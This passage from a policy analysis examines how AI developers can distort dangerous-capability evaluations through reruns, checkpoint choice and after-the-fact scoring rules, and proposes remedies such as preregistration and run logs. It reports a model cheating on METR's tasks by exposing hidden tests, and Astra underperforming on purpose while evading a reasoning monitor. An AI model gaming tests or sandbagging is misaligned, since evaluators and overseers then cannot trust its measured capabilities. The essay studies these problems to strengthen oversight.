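Outside testers may have less time than the developer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, when earlier testers had had months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may speed up tests a computer can run, but it can't make up for every hour an expert would have spent looking for something unexpected. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had limited time to test whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor it, and did not complete the part of its study in which the model carries out long tasks with tools.

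A test can also be too short because the released product uses more computing power than the tested version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it did not repeat its safety evaluations in the pro setting, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. It considered the results from the ordinary setting a strong proxy. That is a reasonable guess if parallel reasoning adds little, but when a model solves a task only once in 20 attempts, extra attempts matter most.

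### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

If several checkpoints from a model's training are equally capable, reporting the lowest score among them has the same effect as reporting the lowest of several reruns. But later checkpoints are often more capable. Suppose an early one solves each of the 40 tasks with probability 0.15 and the final one with probability 0.25. The early checkpoint passes a single run 61% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the final one, so the developer can pass without much luck by testing the early one.

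This is a problem if the developer releases the stronger checkpoint, because the passing score then describes a model that nobody will use. If it releases the weaker one, the public gets a less dangerous model, which is what the assessment is for. The table shows the average score an approver would get from two follow-up tests.

| What the developer did | Fresh test of the reported checkpoint | Fresh test of the released model |
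|---|---|---|
| Reported the luckiest of several equal checkpoints | 25% | 25% |
| Tested a weaker checkpoint and released it | 15% | 15% |
| Tested a weaker checkpoint and released a stronger one | 15% | 25% |

Repeating the test on the reported checkpoint can therefore reveal whether a score was lucky, but only testing the released model can reveal whether the developer released a different version.

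The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had often run safety tests on checkpoints earlier than the models it released. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models. If so, testing the earlier versions made little difference, but an outsider would need scores for both versions to check.

Anthropic currently tests several snapshots, its word for checkpoints, during training. It bases its judgement of the model's risk on the capabilities of the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. The trend makes a lucky score easier to recognise. If three earlier snapshots had scored 18%, 21% and 24% and the final one scored 14%, the drop would need an explanation. Because Anthropic both produces and judges this evidence, the trend is most useful to outsiders if they can see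 the earlier scores.

The system card leaves some doubt about which version produced which result. Anthropic says in its summary of findings that it ran all the risk evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says several scores come from an earlier *helpful-only* snapshot, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested the final version on the automated tasks relevant to novel biological weapons, but participants in the expert exercises generally used the earlier snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative.

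The helpful-only snapshot is older than the final version but may be a better guide to the danger. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly, and someone might later find a way around the refusals. Anthropic notes that this snapshot also sometimes refused or underperformed, and judges that this did not affect its conclusions.

OpenAI tested both the ordinary version of Astra and a helpful-only version on several biology tasks. When predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. When predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. Neither version scored higher on every task, so a developer that tested only one could have got the lower score by chance or by choice. For the protein test, OpenAI states that its table shows the higher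 result. Picking the higher score makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely, whereas a developer seeking a pass would pick the lower one. Both results were well below OpenAI's warning level of 0.60.

OpenAI also gave pre-release checkpoints to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. To finish before the release, an outside evaluator often has to start before the final version exists. Testing early leaves more time but increases the risk that the model will change afterwards.

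Models also change after release. Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google decides whether to repeat the assessment for a later version by asking whether the model has become materially more capable and whether the gain could undermine the reasons for judging its risks acceptable. It judges whether capability has increased partly from general benchmarks, which may miss a gain in one dangerous skill.

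Under its framework, Google intends to compare each new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, not with the last release. This would prevent a developer from avoiding a new assessment by making many small changes. If each of six updates raised a model's score by 2 points, no single update would look important, but Google's comparison would show a rise of 12 points by the sixth. How well this works will depend on how large a gain Google considers material.

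### Deciding which runs count

OpenAI gave the research organisation METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, so there was no doubt about the version. METR (2026) still got three very different results from the same set of runs because the model often cheated.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. For example, Sol's intermediate submissions on one task included code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

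| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

If a rule required extra safeguards above 50 hours, Sol would need them under two of these methods but not under the third. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

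The way an evaluator treats a few runs can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts, of which 12 are legitimate successes, 10 involve cheating and 18 are failures. Its score is 30% (12 out of 40) if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 40% (12 out of 30) if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 55% (22 out of 40) if the evaluator counts them as successes.

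Discarding runs is neutral only if the discarded runs are like the others. In METR's evaluation, it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting every cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

METR's standard method gave the lowest figure, which a developer would prefer, but METR had not chosen the method to suit this model. It also published all three figures. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results, and report only one figure, could cut the estimate by a factor of more than 20 without rerunning anything. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

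To decide whether Sol was dangerous, METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. METR did not rely on the time horizon, its main measurement, which had failed, so its conclusion depended partly on evidence from the applicant.

Refusals raise the same difficulty. In the Astra assessment, OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon might need. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so the result depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI used the higher figure, and treats Astra as having high biological capability. SecureBio excluded refused questions from its own scores, which assumes that the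 model would have done about as well on them as on the rest.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest record of developers selecting among many versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where they want high scores. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models, and the industry and the press follow the ranking closely.

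Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site had an unstated policy of letting some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. In one month before the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested as many as 27 variants. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

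Even if all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues ran simulations based on the site's data and also submitted private variants of their own. Both methods showed that developers could raise their ratings by choosing the best-scoring variant. Some of Meta's variants were probably better than others, so part of the gain from choosing would have been real.

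Private testing also lets developers learn what Chatbot Arena's users like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. As with a drug company's pilot tests, what developers learn can raise the score more than it raises the model's general quality.

The site's operators disputed the study's conclusions and defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The researchers object mainly to the secrecy. They accept that there are valid reasons for testing unreleased models, but want the site to publish every score and limit the number of private variants.

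The study shows that major developers will run many private attempts on Chatbot Arena and publish the best when attempts take few resources and the rules allow it. Automated capability tests also take few resources and are easy to run in private. Chatbot Arena is not a safety test, though, and a developer that picks its most popular variant there is not hiding a danger.

### Evidence of rerunning until a pass

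None of this evidence shows a developer rerunning a dangerous-capability test until its model passed. Readers cannot tell from a published score whether this happened unless they also have a record of every run.

Developers have less reason than drug companies to retest until they get a good result when a bad result does not stop a release. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability and released it anyway, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks with a warning level of 0.80. Scoring just below that level by chance would have gained it little, because it already treats its recent models as able to help people make known biological weapons and applies the corresponding safeguards.

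A developer has more to gain from scoring just below a capability level if it has not yet reached that level and crossing it would bring new costs or delays. In one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, a model has to find 41 real bugs from the company's research. Astra found 32 of them, a score of 78.05%, which was below OpenAI's warning level for High capability. If Astra had about the same chance of finding each bug, its score would typically vary by six or seven percentage points from one run to the next. A model that scored only a few points above the warning level could therefore fall below it on a rerun.

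If a model held back in every run, a complete record of the runs would not help, and neither averaging them nor testing the final checkpoint would correct its low score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra can underperform on tests without detection when testers push it to. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra missed on purpose. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hold back, not that it does so in ordinary assessments.

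## Which rules would limit reruns and checkpoint choice

A developer gains from rerunning an assessment or choosing among checkpoints only if it can decide afterwards which result counts. Most possible remedies take that decision away from the developer or let outsiders see how it was made.

### Fixing the protocol in advance

A developer could file a plan before it tests. The plan would state which version it will test, how many runs it will do, how many attempts and how much time it will allow for each task, how it will treat refusals and cheating, and how it will combine the scores. The developer could then no longer rerun until it passed or choose a scoring method after seeing the results. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating alone changed the estimate from 11 hours to over 270 hours.

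The answer format can also affect the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models a virology test in which they picked one answer per question, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so this is no sign of bad faith, but a developer that could choose the format after seeing the scores could hide an improvement on purpose.

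Researchers already work under plans like this. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, fixed its dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test. It also capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt.

A plan takes little computing power, but it can be awkward to follow when a test breaks halfway through. The developer should then be free to repair the test, as long as it records the fault and reports the scores from before and after the repair. A plan also doesn't prevent secret pilot runs, just as registration doesn't in drug testing. An outside body could make such runs harder by withholding the tasks until it has the plan.

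### Judging by the highest score

Another rule would let the developer run the assessment as often as it liked but judge the model by its highest score. Extra runs could then only hurt the developer. The table compares four ways of judging ten runs of the earlier 40-task assessment, where a safe model solves each task with probability 0.1 and a dangerous one with probability 0.25.

| What has to be at or below the limit | Limit | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes |
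|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 15% | over 99.9% | 64% |
| Average score | 15% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Highest score | 15% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| Highest score | 22.5% | 95% | under 0.1% |

If the limit stays at 15%, judging each model by its highest score would fail about two thirds of safe models. The approver can avoid most of these false alarms by raising the limit to suit the number of runs.

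The average of ten runs is a better measure than the highest score if every run uses the same setup, but the highest score is more useful when the setups differ. Suppose a model scores 5% in nine runs with a plain prompt and 30% in a tenth run with good tools. The average is 7.5%, which would pass, although anyone with the same tools could get 30%. The highest score is also more useful for comparing checkpoints if the developer might release any of them.

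However, this rule gives developers a reason to test as little as possible. With one run and a 15% limit, the dangerous model still passes 9.6% of the time. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs and a minimum standard for tools and prompts.

### A test the developer can stop at any time

A developer may not want to fix the number of tasks in advance, and an e-value would let it stop testing at any point without raising the false pass rate above a set limit. Suppose the approver presumes that a model solves at least 25% of the tasks in a large pool, and the developer has to refute this before it can release the model without extra safeguards. The e-value starts at 1 and has to reach 20, which keeps the chance of wrongly refuting the presumption at or below 5%.

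The simplest test in Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, gives the multipliers. It compares the 25% in the claim with a lower rate, here 10%:

failed attempt: 0.90/0.75 = 1.2

success: 0.10/0.25 = 0.4

The multipliers average 1 if the model really solves 25% of tasks, as an e-value requires. Sixteen failures in a row bring the evidence to 18.5 and a seventeenth brings it to 22.2, so the developer needs at least 17 attempts. Each task the model solves makes the test six tasks longer, counting the solved task and the five extra failures needed to offset it.

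| Share of tasks the model solves | Average number of tasks needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | about 42 |
| 15% | about 170 |

A model that solves exactly 25% of tasks has about a 4.6% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the developer continues. But models just below the threshold also have trouble passing. The evidence tends to shrink for models that solve more than about 17% of tasks, and a model that solves 20% has only about a 27% chance of ever passing. The approver could use smaller bets to give such models a better chance, though safer models would then need more tasks.

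The 5% limit depends on how the developer picks the tasks. Suppose the tasks come in batches of 17 that all need the same skill, and a dangerous model has a quarter of the skills. The model will fail the whole first batch 75% of the time, and those 17 failures are enough for the developer to pass. Drawing each task at random from the whole pool would prevent this.

Some e-value tests do not require independent results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses one that restricts only the expected value of the next result, given all the earlier ones. With such a test, the developer in the capability test would be refuting the claim that the model always has at least a 25% chance of solving the next task. That claim is false for the model with a quarter of the skills, because after failing one task in a batch it is certain to fail the rest. Refuting the claim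 would not show that the model solves less than 25% of tasks overall.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how often two models fail on the same mission. They ran 18,000 missions across three experimental conditions, with two models working one after the other. The second model was sometimes different from the first. When both were the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Although these were agents passing work to each other rather than separate test tasks, the result is a reason not to count one model's failures as independent evidence.

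The test also covers only the conditions the developer used. A model that solves 30% of tasks with good tools and 5% with a plain prompt would pass after about 24 tasks if the developer used the plain prompt. A model that underperformed on purpose could pass just as quickly.

The guarantee fails if the developer leaves out runs, as it would with any e-value. For example, a model that solves 25% has about a 38% chance of passing if the developer reports only the best of ten fresh attempts.

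### Letting an auditor choose the next task

In the test above, the developer must not choose the tasks, since it could pick ones its model was sure to fail. Zhou and colleagues study the opposite case, where an auditor uses each result to decide where to look next for weaknesses in an AI system. Tasks chosen this way can refute the claim that the system meets a minimum standard in every sizeable group of cases, though they cannot measure its average performance. They can refute the claim because, if it is true, no choice of groups will make the auditor money on average.

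The system passes the audit only if the evidence refutes a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully refute this claim before the budget runs out. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as it has proved a weakness, but it cannot stop early and certify that there is none. Even a full audit shows only that this auditor's strategy found no weakness, unless the auditor is good enough to find any that exists.

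The first test of the method used science questions and simulated systems that did worse in chemistry. An automated auditor that learned from each result found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. Systems with a real weakness often passed the fixed plans. An auditor told where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 observations.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The standard was 83%, so the system met it overall but fell short in several categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the category of each case.

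An outside evaluator could use the same idea to look for a dangerous capability. The evaluator would test the claim that the model solves at most 10% of the tasks in any sizeable group by betting that the rate is 25% in the groups it chooses. Each success would multiply the evidence against the claim by 2.5 and each failure by 0.83, so four successes in seven tasks would be enough to refute it. The evaluator could therefore follow up anything suspicious, but would have to prove danger, whereas in the earlier test the developer had to disprove it. Zhou and colleagues used only automated auditors and left teams of people and AI systems to future work.

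### Reporting every run

If a developer had to report every run, the approver could combine the scores itself. The rule would cost little, because the developer has already paid for the runs. Deciding what counts as a run is difficult, because developers abandon some runs, use others to fix software, and test many checkpoints during training. A strict rule would count anything that produced a score on the assessment's tasks and require the developer to give a reason for each run it wanted to exclude.

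The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, requires slightly less than this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up this checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report has to state which versions of the model the developer tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, the report earns full credit only if it estimates the difference in capability.

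The checklist calls for results to be reported with suitable summary statistics and a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues expect the statistics will usually be the mean and the maximum. For full credit, a report must also give the number of runs "included for the statistics reported". A developer that made ten runs and averaged five of them could meet this requirement by writing "five". Another item, meant partly to discourage cherry-picking, covers tests under different conditions, but it concerns major changes such as different safeguards or tools, so it would not reveal a repeat of the same test.

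Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers wrote these reports before the checklist existed. Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. Each report had at least one test on which fewer than half of the applicable items were fully or partly met. For example, the o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

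None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusions. This matters for reruns because a developer that has not said in advance what would count as a bad result can explain one away. Reed and colleagues chose developers that were already among the most open, and thought reports in general were becoming more detailed.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluations of all kinds. From a review of 52 papers, Reuel and colleagues derived a list of good practices that includes registering an evaluation's design, filing an analysis plan that outsiders can verify, committing in advance to what the report will contain, and logging runs as they happen. But the cards draw on material that developers have already published. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, because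 having to fill in extra forms has discouraged evaluators from using earlier reporting tools.

Their figures show how little information outsiders usually have. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, results came from only one party. Readers can see from a card that a setting is missing, but they can't tell from it whether nine other runs went unreported.

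### Testing the released version

Requiring the developer to test the exact version it releases would stop it from reporting a weaker checkpoint's score. The developer could make this checkable by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's files at the test and again at release. The rule would not prevent reruns on the final version. It would also require the developer to repeat the test after any update that might matter.

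The main drawback of testing the final version is delay, because some assessments take experts weeks and cannot begin until training ends. A compromise would be to run the slow tests on a late checkpoint and repeat only the automated ones on the final version. If the final version exceeded the 15% limit, the developer would have to repeat the slow tests as well. A version that solves 25% of the 40 tasks on average would exceed that limit in a single fresh run about 90% of the time.

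This works only if the automated tests respond to the same improvements as the expert ones. It also requires outsiders to know that the repeat was the first run on the final version, not the best of several runs.

### Outside evaluators and the run logs

All of these rules depend on a complete list of runs. An outside evaluator could check the list against the developer's logs, which would show when each run started, which checkpoint it used and how it ended. Records of computing use could reveal tests missing from the logs, although a short automated test might be hard to pick out. The evaluator could also rerun a random sample of tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

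Access would not be enough if the developer could replace an evaluator for being too strict. The evaluator would be in a stronger position if someone other than the developer appointed it and paid it a fixed fee, as with the auditors in Gujarat. It should also be free to publish without the developer's approval.

Checks inside the companies are not yet a substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The scores measure the commitments in the policies, so some companies may do more in practice.

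### Laws and pledges

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office the evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's most serious risks, with an account of how they ran and scored the tests. This duty seems to cover a failed run that came before a passing one. But the Code sets no limit on reruns, and the developer initially judges which results are relevant.

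California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer might therefore be required to report every run, but only if its framework promised to. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were mostly vague, using phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%.

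Illinois's audit law applies from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. An audit can limit reruns only if the auditor sees the abandoned runs as well as the reported ones. A registry can discourage developers from shopping among auditors if it records when a developer drops an auditor and why. The EU's medical device rules are a useful model because they require manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals and applications they withdrew.

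In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary. An evaluator inside a company could watch runs as they happened and would be much harder to mislead than one who received a finished report. How much the pledges limit reruns will depend on whether the evaluators can see every log and whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad result.

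### Cost, speed and security

Registration seems necessary even for capability tests that take seconds to run, because these are the easiest to rerun in secret. Developers can object that registering such quick tests is pointless. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) quotes Horton and colleagues making this argument about experiments that cost a dollar each. The paper replies that high costs discourage people from trying many versions of an experiment until one works, so cheap experiments need registration to discourage this instead. Quick tests would be the most tedious to register one by one, but software could log them automatically.

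The objection about speed is stronger. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for registration in AI research, acknowledges that registration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. A developer can write most of its plan while the model is still training, so writing the plan need not delay a release. Testing the final version does take time after training ends. A company will be at a disadvantage if its competitors skip this step, which is a reason to impose the rule on all companies at once.

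Some details of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker, and publishing the tasks could put them in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement that it has seen them. The number of runs, their dates and the versions tested would rarely help an attacker, so security is a weak reason for keeping them private.

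Developers may also want to judge a model on all the evidence, without being bound by a score they chose months earlier. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher level of risk. A developer could still depart from it, but would have to do so openly.
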